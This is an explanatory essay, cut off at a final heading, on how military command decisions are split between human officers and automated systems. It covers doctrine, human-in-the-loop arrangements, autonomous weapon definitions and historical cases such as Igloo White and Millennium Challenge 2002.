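# Human and automated decision authority in military command and control

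## Command, control and the automation of decisions

Command and control is the system armed forces use to decide what to do and to direct the people and equipment that do it. Machines have long helped with this. In 1940 the Royal Air Force used radar information to direct its fighters from operations rooms, and decision-support software dates from the 1970s. Artificial intelligence (AI) has extended the role of machines to sorting surveillance images, proposing targets and ranking plans, and some weapons can select and attack a target without human approval.

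How far command decisions should be automated depends partly on what one thinks command is. People who take the human-centred view see it as fundamentally a matter of human judgement, which machines may inform but not replace. Those who take the technology-centred view see it as information processing, so they think better and faster processing makes better command. Both sides use the same few terms, often loosely, and some of their disagreements are about what those terms mean.

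### What command consists of

Command is the lawful authority to direct forces, along with the responsibility and accountability that authority brings. Control is the direction and monitoring of forces as they carry out a commander's decisions. A brigade commander who decides to hold a bridge exercises command. The headquarters that tracks the battalions, notices that one is low on fuel and reroutes a convoy exercises control on the commander's behalf. Usage varies. In US joint doctrine, according to Air University's *Command and Control Terms of Reference*, command is authority over subordinates, and control is the communication that conveys the commander's decisions and intent. The US Army treats the two as a single activity, which the Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* describes as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander".

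These definitions come from doctrine, the official written principles by which a force plans and fights. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) gives a fuller account than either American definition, dividing command into five elements: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. This division raises the question of how many of the five a machine could perform.

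Decision-making is the clearest candidate for automation, at least in part. The Australian Defence Force assigns ammunition usage, movement rates and fuel consumption to the "science" of war, because they can be reduced to numbers and tables. When there is time, or when the calculations are too complex for intuition, it recommends an analytical method of generating several options, comparing them against set criteria and choosing the best. Software can follow this method. For most decisions in combat, the Force prefers intuition, meaning an experienced commander's ability to recognise the kind of situation and settle on the first workable answer. But much current AI also recognises patterns, so a preference for intuition does not by itself rule out automating those decisions. Evidence is needed to establish whether a machine can recognise the right patterns in a new war.

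Leadership is harder to imagine in a machine. The Australian advice to commanders includes being seen and heard and sharing the risk and hardship of the people they lead. A program can issue a clear order, but it does not share the risk of those who carry it out.

Law and custom confer authority, responsibility and accountability, and more processing power cannot produce them. In Australia, the Defence Act 1903 gives command of the force to its chief, who assigns it to other commanders as individuals, never as a group. Parliament could in principle change the statute to let a machine hold command. Accountability would still be difficult, because the penalties for a failed commander range from removal and court martial to trial before an international court, and these would have no effect on software. An engineer can switch off a faulty system, but doing so does not hold the system accountable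 for what it did.

The Australian Defence Force writes that command depends on "actions only human beings can perform", but it offers little argument for the claim, and its own account of delegation casts doubt on it. Under that account, commanders may delegate decisions to subordinates but remain accountable for the results, "regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault". After a 2017 raid in Yemen killed an American serviceman and several civilians, General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command, told a Senate committee that he was responsible as commander for the region. If a general can be accountable for a decision made several ranks below, accountability alone does not show why the same general could not be accountable for a decision made by a machine. Whether machines make the decisions well enough remains in dispute, as does whether it is fair to hold someone accountable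 for a process they may be unable to follow.

Mission command is a developed form of delegation between people, in which superiors state the purpose and subordinates choose how to achieve it. Western armies adopted it from Prussian practice. Prescriptive command, at the other end of the scale, relies on detailed orders and leaves little room for initiative. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) consider whether a machine could be the subordinate, and set out an earlier assessment of each principle of mission command. The answer is yes for competence and the acceptance of risk, but no for mutual trust, because a machine does not come to trust its commander, even if the commander grows confident in it. For shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative, the answer is "yes and no", depending on the context. The yes for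 risk seems too generous. Hepworth and colleagues defend it on the ground that machines can quantify risk, but that is only part of accepting risk in Australian doctrine, which means letting subordinates act, living with their mistakes and answering for them.

### Authority and influence

Decision authority is the recognised right to make a given decision. An investigator can use it to establish whose name belongs on an order, but may learn very little from it about what settled the outcome. Whatever settled the outcome had effective influence, which people or equipment can have without any authority.

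Military staffs have long influenced decisions they have no authority to make. Staff officers gather information, prepare options and recommend one of them. The commander decides, and the staff carry out the decision even if it went against their advice. The commander formally holds all the authority but seldom picks an option the staff did not present. The Battle of Britain, which the Australian Defence Force uses as a case study, provides an example. Raw radar reports went first to a filter room, where staff resolved conflicts between them, and then to operations rooms, where staff assembled the "big picture" and decided which fighters to send where. The filter room staff could not order a squadron into the air, but if they misread a raid, the wrong fighters or none at all would meet it.

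AI systems often do the job the filter room did. Hepworth and colleagues describe a system that merges many sensor feeds into one picture for commanders but makes no recommendations. It still shapes what the commanders think and so, perhaps, what they decide. They add, fairly, that the same is true of any information a person reads, so influence alone is no objection to using a machine. It becomes a concern when the person with authority has no independent means of checking the machine's output, or no time to use them. A rough test is to consider changing the software's output and the officer separately. If a different output would have led to a different strike, but a different officer would have made no difference, then the software had the influence even though the officer had the authority.

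### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Two models of the path from information to action recur throughout the literature. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. The observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, developed by the American colonel John Boyd, describes how a decision-maker takes in information, makes sense of it, chooses, acts, and then observes what has changed. Militaries value the cycle because of the claim that the side which completes it faster gains an advantage.

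A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends options which a person may accept or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) maps such systems onto Boyd's cycle. In the observe and orient phases, the software parses raw intelligence and builds a coherent picture from scattered sources. In the decide phase, it can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action. One of the paper's examples is MetaConstellation, a product of the American software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar, acoustic sensors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and uses computer-vision models to detect and follow objects in the images. According to Palantir, users can set rules that trigger automatic alerts and ask the system questions in plain English.

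An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has activated it, with no further action by an operator. This definition follows the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which Hepworth and colleagues call the most commonly cited source. The wording may change because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update, as US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) noted in a letter to the Secretary of Defense.

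Most of the AI now used in strikes is decision support, partly because the attack itself is the only step in the kill chain that needs a weapon. Finding, identifying and ranking targets, and assessing the damage afterwards, all depend on analysing data, and modern sensors collect far more of it than human analysts can read. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, points to the war in Iran, where AI already automates or advises on steps before and after aiming and firing.

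Whether the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems covers a targeting function can depend on where the function is installed. Suppose that software in a headquarters sifts drone video, marks a building as a command post and puts it at the top of a list. An officer approves the entry and a pilot bombs the building. The software may have done more than anyone to select that target, but the directive expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so its requirements for testing and human judgement do not apply to the software. The law of war still governs the strike. If engineers build a similar ranking function into a weapon, the directive does apply, and it classes the weapon as semi-autonomous so long as an operator still chooses the target.

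### One engagement, three arrangements

People usually describe a human's role in an attack by its position relative to a "loop" of decision and action. A human in the loop approves each action, while a human on the loop supervises and can stop an action. When humans are out of the loop, nobody takes part once the system is active.

In a hypothetical case, a missile battery guarding an airfield at night detects an aircraft on radar. The aircraft is sixty kilometres away and heading for the base at fifteen kilometres a minute, so the crew have at most four minutes before it arrives. It sends no identification signal and does not answer the radio. It could be an attacker, a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder or an airliner off its route. The battery's software compares the track with flight plans and known attack profiles and labels it "probable hostile".

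When a human is in the loop, the system shows a target's label with a proposal to fire and waits for the officer in charge to approve. The officer can call a neighbouring unit or wait another minute before deciding. If the officer refuses or does not respond, the system does not fire.

With an officer on the loop, the crew set the battery in advance to engage any track that meets its criteria. The screen shows the track's label and a countdown, and the officer can cancel the engagement. If nobody acts, the missile launches, whereas with an officer in the loop it would not. Crews accept on-the-loop control when attacks may be too fast or too numerous for anyone to approve each shot, and the US directive has a category for such supervised defences.

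When the crew of an air-defence battery are out of the loop, they have switched it on and gone to a shelter with no link to it. The battery fires or holds fire according to criteria that people wrote hours or months earlier. People also drew the defended zone and chose to activate the system that night, but they judged a class of aircraft in advance, without assessing the particular aircraft that the battery detects.

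Just Security roughly equates "human in the loop" with the US category of semi-autonomous weapons, and "human on the loop" with "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons. The supervised battery therefore counts as autonomous, which surprises people who assume the word means unsupervised. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive.

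A weapon's place in this scheme can depend as much on settings and orders as on engineering. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company markets it as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive explained in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. Just Security contrasts the Altius with the V2U, a Russian attack drone that reportedly runs the entire kill chain without an operator.

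An officer's position in or on the loop also indicates their authority much better than their influence. If the officer who must approve each launch receives the label with twenty seconds left and no reasons attached, approval is close to a formality. An officer on the loop with a separate radar picture and three minutes to act may have a good deal more effect on what happens.

Two standards are meant to specify what being in the loop leaves out. The US directive's standard for the use of force is "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the directive does not define which level is appropriate. Meaningful human control, a contested standard, requires that people understand, direct and be able to stop each use of force. Hepworth and colleagues think it is too restrictive for military use. They report four features that recur in its many definitions: operators with enough training and information,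 a means of intervening with enough time to use it, a predictable and well-tested system, and a framework of accountability. The officer with twenty seconds is in the loop but would probably not have enough time to meet this standard.

Even with enough time, an officer can misjudge how far to trust an automated system. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, as when an officer fires on a "probable hostile" although the flight plan on the desk shows an airliner. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is more reliable than human judgment, as when an officer dismisses a correct warning because the system gave a false alarm the week before. A crew trained to doubt the system may avoid automation bias but reject correct advice. Any case for or against automating a decision therefore has to count both kinds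 of error and compare them with the mistakes crews make without automated advice.

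## The human-centred view: command as judgement

People who hold the human-centred view usually accept that machines calculate better than officers do, but they claim that the central decisions of command are not calculations. They argue that war is uncertain, that the enemy is trying to defeat whatever plan one adopts, and that each war differs from those before it. Rules and data drawn from past wars therefore stop giving reliable guidance at some point. Somebody then has to judge what is going on and what matters, and they conclude that this must be a human. The evidence for the earlier steps of this argument is much better than the evidence for the last step, that the judgement must be human.

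### Where rules run out

The argument goes back to Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought in the Napoleonic Wars and wrote *On War* (1832). He used the word "friction" for the delays, breakdowns, misunderstandings and bad luck that make even simple tasks difficult in war. Other theorists of the time hoped to reduce generalship to fixed rules about material factors such as numbers. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) sets out why Clausewitz thought they would fail. Such rules cover the numbers of soldiers and guns but leave out courage and the will to fight. They treat the enemy as passive, when each side reacts to the other. They also depend on accurate information, which commanders seldom have.

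Clausewitz thought that where rules fail, a commander needs *coup d'oeil*, "the quick recognition of a truth that the mind would ordinarily miss", and the determination to act on what they have seen. He believed *coup d'oeil* was partly a talent and partly the product of experience.

Gallitelli's main example of misplaced faith in numbers is the Vietnam War. Holding ground meant little, so the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors, and even accurate counts would have been a poor guide to how determined the Viet Cong were. In a study by General Douglas Kinnard, only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure. Better computers might have caught some of the false reports, but choosing a better measure required judgement about what the war was about. The example does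 not show that human judgement is good, because the people in charge failed to choose a better measure.

War does have patterns. The analyst Christopher Lawrence, whose work Gallitelli also discusses, used a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991 to argue that force ratios and rates of advance help to explain who wins. Clausewitz called superior numbers "the most common element in victory". Lawrence adds morale, training and surprise, which are harder to measure. Rules seem to vary in how well they apply to a new war. A fuel calculation may still be almost entirely correct when the war starts, while a forecast of when the enemy will give up may be useless from the first day.

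### Mission command and the person on the spot

If nobody can foresee the course of a battle, there is a case for leaving decisions to the people who can see it. Mission command grew out of the nineteenth-century Prussian military reforms, and technology was an important reason for it. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, distances had become so long and movement so fast that a general could no longer direct a battle from the centre. Under the Prussian system, *Auftragstaktik*, superiors set only the intent, an arrangement that John Boyd later compared to a contract between superior and subordinate.

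In *Command in War* (1985), the military historian Martin van Creveld found that an "endless search for certainty" was the one constant in campaigns from Napoleon's to Vietnam. The telegraph, the radio and the helicopter gave commanders new possibilities but also new limitations. The armies he held up as models, among them the Roman legions, Moltke's Prussians and the Israeli divisions of 1967, gave subordinates the initiative. In *Command in the Twenty-First Century* (2019), the sociologist Anthony King objects that van Creveld treats mission command as superior in every age, whatever the conditions.

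Observers credited mission command with Ukraine's tactical advantage over Russia's rigid system in the early months of the 2022 invasion. The effect of command style in such cases is hard to separate from that of morale, training or fighting on home ground. The cases suggest that an officer on the spot often decides better than a distant general, but because they compare only people, they do not show whether that officer would decide better than a machine in the same position.

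The Prussian history can even be used to argue against mission command. If generals delegated because they could not see or communicate quickly enough, better sensors and networks might remove the reason for delegating. In the 1990s, some officers already predicted that mission command would be gone by the time every company had digital equipment.

### Orientation

Military writers often cite Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act cycle as an argument for speed. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, thinks this misses the most important part, orientation, which governs the other steps in Boyd's fuller version. Orientation is the picture of the world that people use to interpret what they observe, and Boyd traced it to "genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, and unfolding circumstances". Two officers watching the same video of trucks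 leaving a town may see a retreat or a trap, depending on what they know of the enemy.

Johnson argues that machine-learning systems lack this background. They find patterns in past data and use them to fill gaps, which works well enough for navigation and logistics but badly where data are sparse or an enemy has changed the rules. Nuclear crises are the extreme case, because they are so rare that a system would have to learn from simulations of how nuclear-armed states behave. People, by contrast, can look for the best explanation of something they have never seen before.

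Johnson also expects AI to weaken mission command at both ends of the hierarchy. In the 1990s the US Marine general Charles Krulak coined the term "strategic corporal" for a junior leader whose actions have political consequences. With AI, that leader must also judge whether a machine's prediction is reliable and whether the system needs adjusting, perhaps during a firefight. Johnson doubts that training can prepare people to do all of this. Senior officers with a live view of the fighting will be tempted to become "tactical generals" who direct it from afar. Their subordinates would then get less practice at making decisions, and would be poorly prepared to act on their own if the enemy cut communications.

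These are reasonable worries about organisation, but the argument about what machines cannot do is weaker. Johnson defends Boyd's cycle as a helpful analogy and acknowledges criticism that it lacks strong empirical support, but an analogy cannot establish the limits of a technology. The article is about narrow, task-specific AI, and Johnson concedes that an artificial general intelligence could in principle complete the whole cycle without people. The need for a human would then depend on the state of the technology, not on the nature of command. General-purpose models can now work through problems outside their training data, so Johnson's description of algorithms as "static, pre-defined, and isolated" no longer fits the most capable systems. Success on those problems does not show whether the models can cope with an enemy who studies and deceives them.

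### Cheaper prediction, more valuable judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, give machines more credit. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, such as what an object in an image is or where a convoy will be tonight, and "judgement" to mean deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, and when a good becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever goes with it, as cheap bread increases demand for butter. Somebody has to decide what to do about each new prediction, so human judgement becomes more valuable.

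Suppose a system estimates an 80 per cent chance that a vehicle is a rocket launcher and a 20 per cent chance that it is a civilian lorry. The law limits such trade-offs, but this example ignores those limits. A strike is worthwhile on average only if 0.8 times the benefit of destroying a launcher exceeds 0.2 times the harm of destroying a lorry, which means the harm must be less than four times the benefit. If a better system raises the chance of a launcher to 95 per cent, the limit rises to nineteen times. The system can estimate these probabilities, but no number of images can establish how bad it is to kill a lorry driver.

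A commander could, however, settle that in advance. If the commander decides that the harm is ten times the benefit, software can apply the ratio and recommend a strike whenever the chance exceeds about 91 per cent. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that people can automate a task when they can specify the judgement beforehand. One decision at the top then covers a large number of cases. They expect such tasks to be uncommon in military operations, and they sort military work by the data available and the difficulty of the judgement:

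| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

When the goal is clear but data are sparse, a decision can look easier to automate than it is. Everybody agrees on the goal of an order to destroy launchers, but a system with poor data may attack the wrong vehicles.

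The boundaries in the table can also shift. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that armed forces that adopt AI are likely to make their procedures more institutionalised so that automated systems can work. The enemy can have the opposite effect. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever opponent to respond to good predictions by changing the problem, and to attack the judgement behind them with disinformation and political controversy.

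In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) found in a formal economic model that prediction and judgement are complements only as long as judgement is not too difficult. In complex environments, the effect of better prediction depends a great deal on whether it makes automated decisions possible. Goldfarb and Lindsay stress how difficult judgement is in war, so one cannot assume that the two are complements there. Even if they are, better prediction would only make good judgement more valuable, and armies may still be short of it.

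Goldfarb and Lindsay also disagree with Johnson about which part of a decision belongs to people. They match prediction to Boyd's orientation step and judgement to the step of deciding. Johnson thinks humans are indispensable to orientation, whereas Goldfarb and Lindsay describe it as the step that AI is now beginning to take over. The Duke of Wellington thought the whole business of war was to work out what one does not know from what one does, which is close to Goldfarb and Lindsay's definition of prediction. If they are right, machines may come to do much of the work of *coup d'oeil* well, and the case for human command rests mainly on deciding how much different outcomes are worth.

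### When a commander's intuition deserves trust

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues studied commanders of firefighting companies, who had no time to compare options. The commanders usually thought of a single plan and ran through it mentally. If it seemed workable they used it, and if not they changed it or turned to the next most plausible plan. They recognised patterns they had learned over more than a decade of real and virtual experience. Later research found the same method in military command, where it closely resembles the intuitive method that the Australian Defence Force prefers for most combat decisions.

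Kahneman's doubts began in the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli military. After field tests and an interview, he would feel certain how well a candidate would do in training and eventually in combat. Results from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but his certainty persisted.

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they compared their work, but they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment with stable links between the cues people can see and what happens next, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition because the events are too irregular for anybody to learn to predict them. Kahneman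 and Klein judged that warfare meets it because, like poker, warfare is highly uncertain but regular enough that the best moves reliably improve the odds.

The comparison with poker fits some parts of war better than others. An air-defence crew can rehearse an engagement hundreds of times and learn within minutes whether it went well. In a long war, a drone pilot may get real feedback every day. A general may command in one or two campaigns, wait months for the results and never learn how much was due to luck. The enemy may also plant false cues, as poker players do, but in poker the deck stays the same. War therefore probably meets the conditions for skilled intuition fairly often for small units and rarely for commanders of whole campaigns. This is a problem for admirers of Clausewitz, who tend to look for genius in the most senior commanders. A famous general may have been skilled or just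 lucky, and Kahneman and Klein warn that people who succeed by chance in irregular environments easily come to believe they are skilled.

These doubts do not automatically favour machines. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professional judgement with statistical or mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies and people did better in 8, with no difference in 65. Algorithms tend to do better where cues are weak, because they apply the cues consistently, and in very regular settings where people's attention lapses. But building an algorithm requires a set of similar cases, a reliable measure of success and conditions that are unlikely to change soon, all of which may be missing in a new kind of war.

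Novelty is therefore a problem for both the experienced officer and the trained algorithm, so proponents of the human-centred view need another reason to prefer the officer. Klein suggests that real experts can often recognise when a situation fits no familiar pattern, and an officer who does so can slow down and investigate. However, people are much worse at recognising when their own hunches have no basis. People and machines may both do poorly with strategic surprise. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to eliminate surprise, partly because the necessary data are often missing or corrupted.

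### How officers learn to judge

If intuition depends on practice, a tool that reduces practice could do harm even when its advice is good. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that this is the main danger of AI in command. They say officers develop *coup d'oeil* by repeatedly making independent judgements, and that those who habitually defer to a system make fewer of them. They add that if different headquarters rely on similar models, fewer people will think differently enough to notice deception. They also warn that designers may build political choices into a system, where commanders cannot see them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to make officers record their reasoning for audit, assign people to challenge plans and keep methods that work without computers.

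John Harvey, a retired Australian air marshal, makes a similar case by comparing large language models with doctrine. Doctrine is general, so officers have to work out how it applies, and that effort trains them. A language model can supply a finished answer. The risk, Harvey writes in *From aye, aye to AI*, is that a person "ratifies a decision they never had to understand". Harvey thinks a well-designed assistant could avoid this by pointing out assumptions, presenting alternatives and pressing the user to justify a plan.

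The mechanism is plausible, and it fits what Kahneman and Klein found about practice. The size of the effect is much less clear. Evidence that people defer to a machine on a particular task does not show that officers lose skill over a career. Researchers would have to follow officers trained with and without such tools for years to find out. Many officers never command in battle, so they learn mostly from study and exercises. If AI made the decisions in those exercises, officers would lose much of their practice. If it instead played a resourceful enemy and gave them quick feedback, they might get more practice than they do now.

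### One commander or many

Clausewitz's account of *coup d'oeil* describes the mind of a single commander. King, who studied American, British, French and German divisions (formations of about 20,000 troops under a major general), argues that this picture is out of date. In the twentieth century, the general defined and managed the mission with a very small staff. Operations now involve more services, allies and political constraints, and generals share decisions with deputies, subordinates and staff, which King calls "collective command". The historian Lawrence Freedman notes in a review of King's work that an American divisional headquarters may have as many as 400 people, ten times the number in the Second World War.

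One of King's examples is General Stanley McChrystal, who led US special operations forces in Iraq. Officers would wake him to approve strikes. Unless he had been following the target the night before, he usually knew only what the officer had just told him, and he came to see his approval as "a rubber stamp that slowed the process". He then gave local commanders more power to act on their own initiative.

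Several generals told King that command cannot be collective. David Petraeus insisted that there is one commander and everybody else is there in support. James Mattis thought that an enemy would "dance around" a force that made decisions in boards. The British general Rupert Smith accepted that the processes King described might be happening, but said they should not be.

King suspects a heroic self-image explains some of this resistance. Freedman (2019), in *Command: Individual or Collective?*, thinks the generals have a better argument. Commanders have always delegated, and it is not clear why delegating more should count as collective command. Somebody still has to choose between options, allocate scarce resources and take the blame for failure. If a group is in charge, there is a risk that nobody will be accountable. Freedman also questions King's comparison over time. A divisional commander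 on the Somme in 1916 was a long way from the politicians, while one in Bosnia in 1997 dealt with them directly, so some of the change may come from the division's new place in the hierarchy.

Freedman and King may both be right, because Freedman writes mostly about authority and King about how decisions are made. King accepts that generals remain the primary decision-makers and that defining the mission is the commander's most important decision. But if dozens of people help produce a decision, its quality depends less on one person's *coup d'oeil* than Clausewitz suggests. Software could then take over parts of the work without replacing the general.

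In *AI, Automation, and War*, King (2025) argues that AI will not replace human commanders. The book draws on interviews with 123 insiders in the United States, Britain and Israel, according to Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026), and finds that armed forces mainly use AI for decision support in planning, targeting and cyber operations. This evidence of current use does not establish what later systems could do. Keeping a senior person in charge also does not ensure that their judgement improves each decision. McChrystal had full authority over the strikes in Iraq, but when he had not followed the target, asking for his approval mostly added delay.

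## The technology-centred view: command as information processing

People who hold the technology-centred view think that much of command is like McChrystal's night-time approvals in Iraq. They describe command as processing information in steps. Sensors collect the information, somebody interprets it, somebody decides what to do, and an order goes out. They see no reason to keep a person in this process if that person slows it without improving the result.

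### The argument

The argument has three steps. First, the force that senses, decides and acts sooner usually wins, because its enemy keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. Second, people are the slowest and least consistent part of the process. They tire, they can attend to only a few things at once, and two officers with the same facts may choose differently. Third, armed forces should therefore hand decisions to machines wherever machines make them better. Someone who holds this view can still leave strategy to generals for as long as generals do it better than machines.

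Recent versions of this view mainly emphasise speed. Watson argues in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* that AI is moving military advantage from explosive power to "decision tempo". The same missile becomes more dangerous if its owner can find a target in minutes instead of hours, because the target has less time to move. Annett (2026) goes further in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, arguing that the pace of operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace already exceeds "the limits of unaided human cognition". Neither supports these claims with measurements, but the United States has been building systems on similar assumptions since the 1950s.

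### SAGE and Igloo White

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, entered service in 1958 to defend North America against Soviet bombers. Its computers combined reports from many radars, tracked each aircraft and calculated where fighters should fly to meet it. Operators identified the tracks and assigned the weapons. Staff in British filter and operations rooms had done the same work in 1940, and much of it was geometry, which suited a computer. Soviet bombers never attacked, so SAGE was never used against an enemy who was trying to confuse it.

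Igloo White began in 1966, when a group of American university scientists known as the Jasons proposed a barrier of electronic sensors across the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the routes through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South. McNamara, who had lost faith in bombing the North, went ahead over the objections of his senior commanders. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how it worked. Aircraft dropped some 20,000 battery-powered sensors, most of which detected sound or ground vibrations. When trucks passed, the sensors sent signals to an aircraft overhead, which relayed them to a centre in Thailand. There, two of the most powerful computers then available matched the signals to a map of the trail, and analysts worked out where the convoy was going and when it would arrive. Attack aircraft could sometimes reach it within five minutes. The sensors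 could not locate individual trucks, so the crews bombed the whole area.

The North Vietnamese soon learned to deceive the system. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official US Air Force history, cites a North Vietnamese general who said his side could tell when an aircraft was planting sensors because it dived at a shallower angle than a bomber. Soldiers then hunted for the sensors and destroyed them, avoided them or tried to fool them, perhaps by playing recordings of trucks. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they also drove animals up the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees. One type of sensor detected sweat and urine.

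Gaps in sensor coverage were probably a more serious weakness than deception. The Americans could plant sensors only along routes they knew about, and the trail may have grown to 12,000 miles of roads and paths. In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks that had come down the trail undetected. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, concluded that the mistake was to assume the sensors covered the road network. The sensors had picked up unusual traffic in some areas before the invasion, but an intelligence officer told Congress that the size and frequency of convoys had not shown that North Vietnam was about to switch from infiltration to a full-scale attack. In Boyd's terms, the system was good for observation but contributed little to orientation.

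The Air Force claimed that the bombing destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks over four dry seasons, but American intelligence agencies discounted pilots' claims by 75 per cent. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported, so they may have been less inflated than critics thought. Even if the claims were accurate, enough supplies got through. Nalty cites an estimate by the Pentagon analyst Thomas Thayer that only about a twentieth of North Vietnam's imports started down the trail and that more than two-thirds of this reached the battlefield. The United States spent about $2 billion on the equipment and roughly $200 million a year to run it.

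The failures on the trail had both technical and human causes. The sensors had worked well in 1968 around Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base, where there was much less ground to watch. On the trail, the Air Force bombed much the same choke points every dry season, and its day aircraft tended to return late in the afternoon, when the ground crews changed shifts. North Vietnamese drivers used the gap before the night patrols arrived. A simple scheduling program might have closed that gap. Faster processing, however, would not have found the unknown roads or distinguished a recording of a truck from a real one.

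### Network-centric warfare

In 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka set out a broader theory, network-centric warfare, in the journal of the US Naval Institute. They argued that armed forces should shift their focus from ships and aircraft to the network that connects them. According to AFCEA, an American association for military communications, the Pentagon gave Congress the following reasoning in 2001. A well-networked force shares more information, which gives its units a better common picture. This picture helps them collaborate and speeds up command, making the force much more effective. *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age* adds that scattered units with superior information can "self-synchronise", or coordinate with one another without waiting for orders. In this version, more information technology would produce more initiative at lower levels, much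 as mission command intends.

Each step in that reasoning can fail. Two units can look at the same screen and draw different conclusions, and an error in a shared picture misleads everyone who uses it. The Marine colonel T. X. Hammes objected early on to the evidence, pointing out in *War Isn't A Rational Business* that Cebrowski and Garstka relied on studies of companies to predict that overmatched enemies would have no choice but to submit. A company that is losing money can leave the market, but an enemy losing a war may carry on by other means.

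Supporters of network-centric warfare saw the fast invasion of Iraq in 2003 as proof of the theory. An article published by AFCEA called the campaign unrivalled in speed and precision, but acknowledged that some military authorities did not think it validated the theory. A weak Iraqi army would also explain a quick victory. *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (Hughes, 2020) judges that the theory fell short of its promise, and repeats a commentator's remark that a "fog of systems" had replaced the fog of war.

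The Pentagon is pursuing the same ambition through Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), for which it published a strategy in 2022. JADC2 is meant to link every service's sensors to any weapon that could use their data, so that an Air Force radar could guide an Army missile. The strategy divides command and control into sensing, making sense and acting, which is close to Boyd's cycle. Connecting all these sensors produces far more data than staffs can read, so AI has a larger role in JADC2 than it had in the networks of the 1990s.

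### Millennium Challenge 2002

A year before the invasion of Iraq, the US military tried out several related ideas in an exercise called Millennium Challenge 2002, which cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members. A "Blue" American force faced a "Red" force representing a hostile state in the Gulf. Blue had some equipment that did not yet exist and a database intended to help it predict the wider effects of each attack. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who distrusted such ideas, commanded Red.

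Van Riper assumed that Blue would intercept his electronic communications. He sent the most sensitive orders by courier, used lights to signal to aircraft and relied on subordinates who already understood his intentions. When Blue demanded Red's surrender and moved its ships into the Gulf, he attacked first, with missiles from land, aircraft and commercial ships and with speedboats full of explosives. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) puts the losses at 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes. The organisers refloated the ships because they still had to rehearse a landing with real troops. They later barred Red from firing at transport aircraft and told it to leave its air defences in the open. Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, eventually admitted in its own report that the scripting had ensured a Blue victory.

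The exercise is weak evidence that low-tech cunning can defeat expensive networks, although it has become a favourite story about that. It was a single run of a simulation, and its results are in dispute. According to The Spokesman-Review, an adjudicator ruled that the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war. Van Riper disagrees in his account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the government declassified in 2024. He reports that when an expert corrected a fault in the simulation of missile defences, the correction saved only one ship. He was hardly a neutral witness, though, and the organisers had placed Blue's ships in the Gulf before play began. People made Blue's decisions, so the exercise did not test whether machines would have decided better. Red also won its battle by acting first, as the technology-centred view recommends,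 so the result counts mainly against the belief that a force needs the better network to act first.

Van Riper's report also suggests that Blue had much of the information it needed. An intelligence assessment twelve days before the attack found that Red's aircraft were training for a near-simultaneous strike on a major American ship. Blue's database also described Red's unusual communications. Yet Blue kept relying on its usual electronic countermeasures, and exercise staff assumed that Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones once its main lines were down. More data would not obviously have helped people who were not using what they had. An automated system might have used it, but the exercise gives no evidence either way.

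### Who decides when everyone can see

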